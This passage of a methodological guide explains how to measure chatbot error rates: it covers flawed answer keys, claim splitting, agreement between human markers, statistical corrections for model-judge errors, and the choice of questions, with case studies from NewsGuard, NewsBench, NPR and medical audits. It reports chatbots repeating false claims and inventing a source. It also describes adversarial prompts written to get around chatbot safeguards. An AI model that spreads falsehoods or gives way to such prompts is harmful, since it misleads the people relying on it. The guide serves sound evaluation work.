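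The researchers extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample. A model judge checked each claim against Wikipedia or selected websites and marked it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. The public audit covered 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects, according to Saeed and Razniewski's companion paper *LLMPEDIA* (2026). The table shows results for subjects that have a Wikipedia article. Its last column gives the error rate if every unverifiable claim is counted as an error.

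| Articles checked | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable | Refuted plus unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link from the start (10 articles) | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6% |
| Six links from the start (102 articles) | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 44% |
| Random sample (567 articles) | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 32% |

An auditor who counted unverifiable claims as errors would report that the error rate rises from 6% to 44% as the subjects become more obscure. The headline might be that the model is wrong nearly half the time, although Wikipedia contradicted only 1% of its claims about the most obscure subjects. An auditor who counted only refuted claims would report that the error rate halves, from 2% to 1%. Leaving unverifiable claims out of the total gives 2.1% and 3.5%, averaged across articles. (The starting figures come from only ten articles, so a few claims could change them noticeably.)

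These figures don't show how many of the claims were false. If the verdicts are right, the share of false claims about the most obscure subjects is between 1% and 44%. In their main paper, Saeed and Razniewski write that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, but their evidence can't establish this. Models could easily make more mistakes about subjects on which little has been written, and Wikipedia is least likely to expose those mistakes. The companion paper says, more cautiously, that the unverifiable claims may be real knowledge or plausible invention.

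Searching more sources can reduce the uncertainty. For an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six unverifiable. The selected websites supported five of those six, so most of the claims missing from Wikipedia were true.

The low rate of refuted claims also depends on the model judge. A human reviewer checked 33 of the judge's "supported" verdicts and agreed with 88% of them. If one of those 33 claims was false, the same proportion across the random sample would mean that about 2% of all claims were false but judged "supported", which is more than the share judged refuted. The check is therefore too small to confirm that so few claims were false.

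Saeed and Razniewski instructed the model judge never to treat a claim's absence from a source as a refutation. This makes sense for an encyclopedia, which leaves most facts out, but it would be wrong for a complete register. If a chatbot names a candidate who is missing from the certified ballot, the omission proves the answer false. For each source, the auditor should decide in advance whether absence counts as evidence that a claim is false.

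### Errors in the key

Even carefully made answer keys contain mistakes. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if two people had independently given the same answer and their sources included at least two different websites. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions, and 56 of the answers did not match the key. Half of these mismatches came from the third person's mistakes or faulty marking. The other 28 came from problems with the question or the stored answer, so Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the set was defective.

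Suppose an auditor uses a key with 1,000 entries, of which 3% are wrong, to test a chatbot that really gives wrong answers 2% of the time. On the 970 good entries, the chatbot makes about 19 mistakes. On the 30 bad ones, it nearly always gives the correct answer, which the auditor marks wrong because it differs from the key. The total is about 49 apparent errors, or 4.9%. In general, if *e* is the true error rate and *k* is the share of bad entries, and the auditor marks every reply to a bad entry wrong, then

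$$\text{apparent error rate} = e(1-k) + k$$

With *e* = 0.02 and *k* = 0.03, this gives 0.0494. About 60% of the apparent errors come from the key.

The effect is largest for accurate chatbots. With the same key, a true error rate of 20% appears as about 22%. But if a company halves its chatbot's error rate from 2% to 1%, the apparent rate falls only from 4.9% to 4.0%. As chatbots improve, auditors need better keys to detect the improvement.

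Mistakes in the key can also hide errors. Suppose the 30 bad entries come from outdated web pages and the chatbot repeats what those pages say, so it gets all 30 wrong. If it also makes 19 mistakes elsewhere, its true error rate is 4.9%, but the auditor marks the 30 answers correct and reports 1.9%. Rechecking every answer marked wrong takes little effort and can catch correct answers wrongly marked as errors, but it won't catch these 30 errors. The auditor also needs to recheck a sample of the answers marked right, preferably against different sources.

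Repairing an answer key can noticeably change a model's score. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller, cleaned version of SimpleQA made at Google. At one stage, the researchers removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. They also corrected some answers and allowed a range for numerical ones. These steps raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4 out of 100, although the model had not changed.

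The 12% is much higher than the 3% that Wei and colleagues estimated, partly because Haas and colleagues had already favored questions that three leading models all got wrong. Questions with wrong stored answers are very likely to be in that group, because correct responses to them are marked wrong. An auditor who keeps only the hardest questions will therefore also keep some with wrong stored answers.

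A question can be unsuitable even when its stored answer is correct. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied how models respond when a user insists on a false answer. Two of the researchers first audited 690 questions, mostly from four older datasets, without seeing how any model had answered them. They accepted 42.6% of the questions from PopQA, 72.8% from TriviaQA, 78.0% from EntityQuestions and 83.6% from NQ-Open.

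The auditors rejected more than half of PopQA's questions, but not necessarily because the stored answers were wrong. To be accepted, a question also had to be unambiguous, have a stable answer and come with suitable rewordings and false alternatives for the experiment. Ambiguity was evidently harder to judge than correctness. Before discussing their ratings, the two auditors agreed 99.3% of the time on whether the stored answer was correct, but only 77% of the time on whether the question had a single unambiguous answer. In a separate test, six models were 21 percentage points more likely to answer both wordings of a question correctly if the auditors had accepted it. Part of that gap might exist because the rejected questions covered harder subjects, but it is consistent with bad questions making models look less accurate.

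### Who decides what is correct

*Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021), a paper about datasets for identifying names in text, raises a question that applies to any answer key: "who gets to decide that some annotation is incorrect?" In a chatbot audit, the auditor decides, so critics can object that on disputed matters the error rate measures how far the chatbot disagrees with the auditor. If the auditor stores "yes" as the answer to whether immigration lowers wages, a chatbot that accurately describes the conflicting studies will score worse than one that just says yes.

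The simplest approach is to restrict the answer key to settled facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a way to do this with existing fact-checking datasets. The researchers used language models to flag suspicious entries, reviewed these themselves, corrected the mistakes, and moved the ambiguous entries into a separate set. An auditor can do the same and leave disputed questions out of the error rate. The resulting rate is easier to defend, but it covers less of what people ask, and chatbots may do worse on the questions left out. The auditor still has to decide which questions are settled, though people with opposing political views can often agree on whether a question is settled even when they disagree about the answer.

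The auditor can also accept several answers, which works well when more than one is true. SimpleQA asked which year an exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car was there in both 2014 and 2015, so the key should accept either. Haas and colleagues accept any longitude between 33.7586 and 33.8022 for Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, since a city has no single exact position. For a disputed causal question, the auditor can require an accurate account of the main positions. The auditor should set these limits, like the rest of the key, before seeing any replies.

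The auditor can also publish the key and invite challenges, as Full Fact does by printing its questions and model answers. Huang and colleagues propose a formal version for AI checkers. A checker whose verdict differs from the key submits its evidence, and a person or a trusted AI system changes the key if that evidence is better than the evidence for the current entry. Each version of the key stays on record, so readers can see which one a score is based on. In a chatbot audit, the auditor would have to mark every chatbot again after a change, because otherwise only the chatbot whose maker complained would benefit.

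Open challenges are a good way to find mistakes in the answer key, but they will probably turn up mostly mistakes that hurt companies' scores, because a company has no reason to report an entry that wrongly makes its chatbot look right. If the auditor only responds to complaints, each round of corrections will tend to lower the published error rate, even if the original key had as many mistakes in the companies' favor as against them. To avoid this, the auditor can also recheck a random sample of unchallenged entries. Publishing the key also lets companies train their models on the answers, so it is best to release it after the test and use new questions next time.

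## Marking answers against the key

Even with a good answer key, someone still has to decide whether each reply agrees with it. Replies often run to several sentences and can be partly right, so two careful people using the same key may mark the same reply differently.

### From a paragraph to a verdict

In the fictional state from the first example, residents can register to vote online or by mail until October 19, 2026, and in person through election day, November 3. Suppose the key also requires the caveat that people registering in person must bring proof of address. A chatbot replies: "You can register online or by mail until October 19, 2026. If you miss that date, you can still register in person at the clerk's office until October 30."

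The marker first splits the reply into four claims that can each be true or false: online registration ends on October 19, mail registration ends on October 19, people can register in person after that, and in-person registration ends on October 30. The marker then compares each claim with the key and finds that the first three agree with it and the last contradicts it. Next, the marker checks the key for required facts missing from the reply, and finds that the reply never mentions proof of address.

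The auditor then rates how severe each error is. If a serious error is defined as one that could keep someone from voting, the October 30 date is a serious error, because a person who remembers on November 2 will think it is too late. The missing caveat is harder to classify, because most people the clerk turns away can go home and fetch a document, but someone who arrives just before closing time on election day can't. Here the auditor counts the omission as minor.

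Finally, the marker combines these findings into a verdict, which depends on the scoring rule. This answer is wrong if one serious error is enough to fail it, right if the majority of claims decides, and 25% wrong if the auditor reports the share of false claims. *DecMetrics* (2025), a paper on splitting text into claims, points out that the score also depends on how many claims the splitter produces. If the marker counts "online or by mail" as one claim instead of two, the answer has three claims and is 33% wrong. Splitting can also change the meaning. A careless splitter might reduce "after October 19 you can register only in person" to "you can register after October 19", which is true but would mislead someone planning to register online.

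Splitting statements into parts helps markers find errors. In *CREDENCE* (2026), it raised an automatic fact-checker's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on claims that were already simple, but by 25.8 points on dense scientific sentences. For those sentences, the researchers judged the whole statement false if any part was false, and uncertain if no part was false but at least one lacked evidence. An auditor can apply the same rule to practical questions, with an exception for errors too small to matter.

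### Human markers

People who know which chatbot wrote an answer may mark their favorite more gently, so auditors usually hide the name, as the EBU did. This blind marking doesn't always work, because markers can recognize a chatbot by its layout and phrasing. In double marking, two people mark the same answers without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third person settles the disagreements.

The percentage of answers on which two markers agree can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two people mark 200 answers and each marks 20 of them wrong. They agree that 10 are wrong and that 170 are right, so they agree on 90% of the answers. But two people who each picked 20 answers at random would agree on 82%, since both would say "right" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "wrong" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

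$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. This describes the agreement between the two people more fairly than 90% does, because of the 30 answers that at least one of them marked wrong, both marked only 10 wrong. Kappa also depends on how common errors are, so auditors should publish the underlying counts with it.

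Two people marking answers can agree perfectly and both be wrong, because they count as agreeing when they miss the same error. In *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation*, Song compared experts in seven fields with crowd workers and found that the crowd workers often missed factual errors that the experts reliably identified.

Using experts creates a different problem in international audits, because few people are experts on the politics of both Peru and Japan. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Media and Journalism Research Center, tested the free versions of eight chatbots on 30 topics in 15 countries. One group of experts wrote or checked a short reference text on each topic. A separate group, with regional or thematic knowledge, then scored the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 on factuality,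 neutrality, balance and tone.

Brazil and Egypt had the highest average factuality score, at 4.38, while Mexico, Romania and Colombia averaged between 3.75 and 3.81. Dragomir and colleagues suggest that chatbots do better where more English-language coverage and official documentation exist. That may be true, but if different people scored different countries, stricter scoring in Mexico would produce the same result. Each published country average appears to be based on 16 scores, one for each chatbot on each of two topics. If so, the gap between Egypt and Mexico is ten points in total. That gap could arise if an expert in Mexico gave a 4 to ten answers that a colleague in Egypt would have given a 5.

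The researchers gave everyone the same description of what each score meant, which should have reduced such differences. They acknowledge that another panel might have scored neutrality or balance differently, but they report no measure of agreement between the experts. An auditor can separate the effect of the markers from that of the countries by having all the experts score some of the same answers, on a subject they all know. If the Mexican experts score those answers half a point lower than the Egyptian experts do, much of the difference between the countries probably comes from the markers. Comparisons between chatbots are more reliable, provided the same people score all eight, because a strict marker lowers every chatbot's score.

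### NewsBench and its model judges

Forum AI launched NewsBench in May 2026. *Introducing NewsBench* describes how the company put 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, healthcare, education and consumer questions to four chatbots, which gave 12,542 answers. At ten minutes per answer, one person would need about 2,100 hours to mark them. Forum AI instead used model judges to assess the answers' factual accuracy, neutrality and source quality.

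About 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. In one large error, Gemini gave 65% to 67% as the increase in Affordable Care Act health insurance premiums in Arkansas, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Other errors were small, such as a stock price that was off by a few dollars. Almost a quarter of answers failed the neutrality check, and about 15% cited an outlet controlled by a foreign state. Forum AI's headline figure of 90% flawed answers about the midterm elections combines all three problems.

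Forum AI has a commercial interest in such results. It evaluates AI systems for a monthly fee and offers AI companies training data, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025). Its first $3 million of funding included money from Perplexity's venture fund, and Perplexity makes a competing chatbot that was not in the test.

Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes how the company built its model judges. Staff interviewed experts about what makes a good answer, turned their views into criteria, and had the experts try these out on real answers. The staff revised the criteria where experts disagreed, then adjusted the judges to match both the experts' verdicts and their reasoning. For NewsBench, they continued until the judges reached 86% agreement with the expert consensus.

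If Forum AI measured the 86% agreement on the same answers it used for the adjustments, the judges probably agree with experts less often on new ones. The announcement also gives only one overall figure, though the judges might match experts better on sources than on facts. And if experts found errors in only 14% of the answers, a judge that never reported an error would also have agreed with them 86% of the time.

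Suppose the judges agreed with experts about factual errors on exactly 86% of the NewsBench answers. If the other 14% were all false alarms by the judges, experts would have found errors in only 16% of answers, and if they were all errors the judges missed, experts would have found errors in 44%. The published error rate of 30% is therefore compatible with any true rate from 16% to 44%, even before allowing for chance in the choice of questions.

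The same calculation for each chatbot gives 5% to 23% for ChatGPT, 11% to 39% for Gemini, 27% to 55% for Claude and 29% to 57% for Grok. If agreement was 86% for every chatbot, ChatGPT really was more accurate than Claude and Grok on these questions, but the ranges for ChatGPT and Gemini overlap too much to tell which was more accurate. But the announcement doesn't give agreement figures for each chatbot, and 86% overall could mean 95% for one and 77% for another.

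A model judge also needs something to check answers against. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. They scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, gives each rating equal weight and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Without outside evidence, the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models designed to reason at length gained just 0.06 on average, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately but Google's very little.

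When the researchers supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best score rose to 0.90. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so this mostly shows that the models could find the right article and copy its conclusion. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are also old now, and choosing among six ratings is harder than marking an answer right or wrong. But comparing a reply with a verified key is much like the task the models did well, so an auditor should give the judge the key instead of asking it whether the reply is true.

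### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If an auditor knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, the published error rate can allow for them. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks wrong. Specificity is the share of right answers that it marks right. The judge's observed error rate is made up of real errors that it catches and right answers that it marks wrong:

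$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

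Suppose the judge marks 85% of wrong answers as wrong (a sensitivity of 0.85) and 90% of right answers as right (a specificity of 0.90). If it marks 20% of all answers wrong, the true error rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1), which is 0.10 / 0.75, or 13.3%. In a set of 1,000 answers, 133 would be wrong and 867 right. The judge would mark 113 of the wrong answers and 87 of the right ones as wrong, so over 40% of the 200 errors it reports would be false alarms.

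Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for model judges. They estimate the share of right answers, so sensitivity and specificity swap places in their version. They also show how to calculate the uncertainty, which is larger because the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have marked. If people mark 200 randomly chosen answers and the judge marks 1,000 others, the corrected 13.3% has a margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points. Having the judge mark a million more answers would reduce this only to 5.7 points.

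The margin would be 4.7 points if the auditor ignored the judge and reported only the human marks on the 200 answers. Lee and colleagues found the same problem when they tested seven real judges on comparisons between chatbot answers. For all seven, human marking alone gave more precise results than the corrected judge. The correction works best when the judge is very accurate and about half the answers are wrong, but most chatbots make far fewer errors.

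Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same human marks. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine a small set of real measurements with a machine's predictions, in fields such as astronomy and ecology. In an audit, the judge marks many answers, and people mark a small random sample of answers of the same kind. The auditor subtracts the judge's average mark on that sample from the human average, then adds the difference to the judge's overall average.

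Suppose the judge marks 20% of 10,000 answers wrong. In a random sample of 200 of them, the judge marks 42 wrong (21%) and people mark 28 wrong (14%). The judge's rate in the sample is 7 percentage points higher than people's, so the corrected error rate for all the answers is 20 − 7, or 13%. The auditor can make this correction without knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general version for evaluating language models:

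$$\text{estimate} = \lambda \times J_{\text{all}} + (H_{\text{sample}} - \lambda \times J_{\text{sample}})$$

$J_{\text{all}}$ is the chatbot's error rate on the large set as marked by the judge, and $H_{\text{sample}}$ and $J_{\text{sample}}$ are its error rates on the sample as marked by humans and by the judge. λ sets how much weight the judge's marks get. Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The estimate is correct on average for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, and a well-chosen λ makes it more precise. For the judge in the example, the best value is about 0.54.

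The table compares the methods when the true error rate is 13.3%, humans mark 200 answers and the same judge marks an unlimited number.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human marks alone | ±4.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±5.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.54 | ±3.6 points |

People working alone would have to mark about 340 answers to reach 3.6 points, so the judge saves them about 140, or 40%. There may not be much room for improvement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof that when the judge is no more capable than the model it marks, no correction can reduce the human marking needed by more than half.

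The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when the sample is not random. Suppose people marked answers from an older chatbot that was wrong 40% of the time. If the judge missed errors in 6% of those answers and raised false alarms in another 6%, the average difference between human and machine marks would be zero. Prediction-powered inference would then leave the judge's 20% error rate for the new chatbot unchanged, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 13.3%. But the correction works here only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both chatbots.

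### When the judge is worse at marking some answers

Both corrections can give wrong results if the judge makes more mistakes on one group's answers and the auditor uses a single correction for everyone. For example, suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time in both English and Spanish, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 in both languages but a specificity of 0.95 in English and 0.80 in Spanish. The human-marked sample is split evenly between the languages, so the auditor uses the average specificity of 0.875.

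| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | 13% | 26.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen, pooled | 0.7% | 19.3% |
| Prediction-powered inference (λ = 1), pooled | 3.3% | 16.8% |

The chatbot is equally accurate for both groups, but the pooled Rogan–Gladen correction makes Spanish speakers appear to get wrong answers almost thirty times as often. Prediction-powered inference still gets the overall error rate right, at 10%, but leaves the false gap between the languages just as large. Having people mark a separate sample for each language solves this, but doubles their work if each sample has to be as large as the original.

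Model judges perform unevenly across languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) compared judges with people on whether models had gone along with requests for misinformation. The judges and people typically agreed on more than 85% of answers, but on notably fewer in Igbo, a language of Nigeria. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reported that human and machine labels in a set of safety tests differed by more than 5% in six of ten languages. Neither study marked answers against a factual key, which may be easier. However, researchers often don't check how well their judges perform. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges across several languages or in languages with little digital text, and found that many trusted the judges too much and relied on just one judge.

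The same problem arises when an auditor compares two models or two versions of a chatbot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but by one judge's uncorrected marks it was 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same sensitivity and specificity for both models increased the error, placing Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49 points).

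This happened because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the numerator. Prediction-powered inference with a separate sample for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler advises publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with their uncertainty, and making weaker claims when they are low or differ between models. If an auditor reports one agreement figure for all chatbots, as Forum AI's announcement does, readers can't check how well the judge marked each one.

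### When the judge shares the chatbot's mistakes

An AI judge may accept a false answer because it would have given the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models tended to share more of their mistakes.

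Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the key for marking the other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Giving the judge a verified key should remove much of this effect, but the judge may still rely on its own answers when a reply contains claims that the key doesn't cover.

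When a judge and a chatbot tend to make the same mistakes, the judge's sensitivity is lower for that chatbot. Suppose a judge has a specificity of 90% and catches 85% of errors in general, but only 50% of those made by a chatbot from the same company. If that chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, the judge marks 18% of its answers wrong. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the general sensitivity of 85%, then gives an error rate of 10.7%, about half the true rate. Human marks on that chatbot's answers would reveal the problem, provided the markers don't see the judge's verdicts first.

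A judge can be harsher on a related model than on others. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), the judge was a modified version of one of the models being tested, and it undervalued that model's free-text answers more than any other's. An auditor therefore can't assume favoritism and adjust for it.

Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their majority vote with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that the panel was worth is

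$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where *k* is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their mistakes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On another set of sentences, the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel only 77.7%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so panels may do better with clear facts. But even when all nine judges gave the same verdict on an item in the first set, they were wrong about 9% of the time, and an auditor who sent only disagreements to a person would miss every one of those errors.

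Human checking is expensive, so researchers have tried to direct it to the answers where it will help most. In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) developed a system that learns from a few human checks which of a judge's verdicts to trust and selects uncertain ones for people to review. They tested it on judges that chose the better of two answers, a more subjective task than marking facts. On 2,949 pairs of answers about coding, GPT-5.4's verdicts matched people's 63.9% of the time, and the system's corrected verdicts matched 67.2% of the time after about 101 human checks. With a weaker judge, a small Qwen model, agreement rose from 53.7% to 77.7% after about 279 checks.

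Having people review the answers on which the judge is most likely to be mistaken can improve individual verdicts. But those answers are not a random sample, so the average difference between human and machine marks on them will not match the average for all answers, and an auditor can't use it as is for prediction-powered inference. Selecting answers this way also raised agreement only slightly more than random selection did. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, agreement rose by 3.33 percentage points when the system chose which answers people checked, and by 2.80 points when Zhang and colleagues chose them at random. An auditor who wants a reliable error rate therefore gives up little by checking a random sample.

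## Choosing which questions to ask

Even with a sound answer key and careful marking, the error rate depends heavily on which questions the auditor asks. The same chatbot might be wrong on 3% of the questions people ask in a normal week, 15% of questions about recently changed laws and 50% of questions written to cause errors. All three figures could be accurate, but readers and journalists often mistake one for another.

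### Typical, high-stakes and adversarial questions

A set of typical questions mirrors what the target population asks, so the chatbot's error rate on it estimates how often people get wrong answers. A high-stakes set focuses on questions where a wrong answer does the most harm, such as those about drug doses or voting deadlines, even if people rarely ask them. An adversarial set, the kind used in red-teaming, contains questions meant to make the chatbot fail. The error rate on this set depends on how hard the testers try, because they can push it almost as high as they like by dropping every question the chatbot answers correctly and writing more like the ones it gets wrong.

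The voting study by de la Fuente and colleagues used a high-stakes set of questions. The researchers picked ten states partly because election rules there had recently changed or were being fought over in court, and more than half of the ordinary questions for each state covered its unusual or changing rules. Chatbots are especially likely to give outdated answers about such rules. The researchers therefore warn against treating their results as typical of the whole country, and the 12% error rate is probably higher than it would be in states whose rules have stayed the same.

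Adversarial questions are not always harder. The models in that study rarely endorsed the false claims in its leading questions, although Muse Spark, the model behind Meta AI, took no clear position in 22% of cases and Gemini in 18%. One likely reason is that fact-checkers have written about noncitizen voting and voting machines for years, while a new identification rule may appear on only a few official pages.

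### NewsGuard's False Claims Monitor

Each round of NewsGuard's regular audit tests chatbots on ten false claims spreading in the news. Testers write three prompts for each claim (Dataconomy, 2025). A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes it is true, and a malicious prompt tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. For an invented rumor that a minister had fled the country, the prompts might be "Has the minister fled?", "Why did the minister flee?" and "Write a news report about the minister's escape." Each chatbot gets 30 prompts, so a round with ten chatbots produces 300 answers.

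NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. By then they had also stopped refusing to answer. The last two rows of the table are based on these figures.

| Outcome | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
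| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of prompts answered | 26% | 35% |

Chatbots asked about these claims in 2025 were more likely to give a false answer than a year earlier, but also more likely to give a correct one. In its press release, NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged that the combined rate of false answers and refusals had fallen from 49% to 35%.

Fewer refusals explain at least part of the rise. If the chatbots of 2024 had answered every prompt, with the same error rate as on the prompts they did answer, they would have repeated 26% of the claims. On that assumption, the end of refusals accounts for 8 of the 17 percentage points, and less accurate answers account for the other 9. But the chatbots may have refused mainly the hardest prompts. If they would have answered 55% of the refused prompts incorrectly, the end of refusals accounts for the whole rise.

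The remaining 9 points are also weak evidence that chatbots got worse at judging claims. If each round had 300 independent answers, chance alone could produce a gap of about 8 points. The real margin is wider because all the chatbots were tested on the same ten claims and NewsGuard chose new claims for each round. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that the companies also gave their chatbots web access during the year, which helped with some prompts but exposed the chatbots to sites that spread the false claims.

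Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. The Decoder lists rates from 10% (3 of 30 prompts) for Claude to 56.67% (17 of 30) for Inflection's chatbot. That gap is probably real, but Gemini's 16.67% differs from Claude's 10% by only two answers.

NewsGuard has since made the audit quarterly. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% for January 2026, across 11 chatbots and ten new claims. The fall from 35% may mean chatbots improved, or only that these claims were easier to debunk. NewsGuard ran another round in May, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

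### Does the mix of prompts match real use?

Critics have complained that the leading and malicious prompts are designed to produce falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* replies that this is "a feature, not a bug." Some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe, and propagandists use them to write false stories in bulk. NewsGuard says its analysts have seen both, as well as ordinary users who were misled, and that it wants to test chatbots where the stakes are highest.

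This is a good reason to test all three kinds of prompt, but not to give them equal weight in an average. There is no evidence that a third of the people who ask about a news rumor are trying to spread it. Suppose a chatbot repeats the false claim for 20% of neutral prompts, 30% of leading ones and 55% of malicious ones. The simple average is 35%, but if 90% of real prompts about such claims were neutral, 9% leading and 1% malicious, the rate would be about 21%. Even that rate would apply only to people who ask about false claims, and many news questions, such as who won an election, don't involve one.

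The malicious prompts also measure something different from accuracy. A person who asks for a fake news report and gets one has not been misled, although people who read the report later may be. Publishing a separate rate for each kind of prompt would be clearer.

NewsGuard's press release describes its work as "red-teaming", but news coverage can easily omit that context. Dataconomy's headline said that chatbots spread false information in one of three responses. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cited the 35% figure as evidence about the information voters would get, though few voters send malicious prompts and the figure was about nine months old.

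In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They left out the malicious prompts. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, with muddled answers counted as failures. In one such answer, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and did not express doubt until the sixth paragraph.

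A Google spokesperson objected that such questions are "rare" and do not represent normal use. That is probably true, so the results can't show how often chatbots mislead people in general. But NPR also put the same questions to ordinary search engines, and found that chatbots left a false story completely unchallenged less often than the search results did. Even if the questions are rare, people who do have one can use this comparison to choose the tool that is more likely to help.

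After seeing the results, Google updated some of its answers, and Microsoft's search engine stopped showing AI summaries for the questions it had failed. An auditor who plans to repeat a test should therefore keep some of the questions private.

### Health questions designed to strain chatbots

In a 2026 BMJ Open study, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 health questions and judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic. Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* that 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The chatbots declined to answer only twice.

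The researchers made the questions harder than usual by choosing five fields where misinformation is common (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance) and wording the questions to push the chatbots toward bad advice. Patient Safety Learning (2026) describes the prompts as "designed to strain models."

Many of the questions still look like ones that people would ask. "Does 5G cause cancer?" has a clear answer. "Which supplements are best for overall health?" is harder because it assumes that supplements improve general health, and a chatbot that only lists some has accepted that assumption. Hedrih also quotes "Will women ever beat men in an elite marathon?", which calls for a prediction and so would not belong in an answer key of settled facts.

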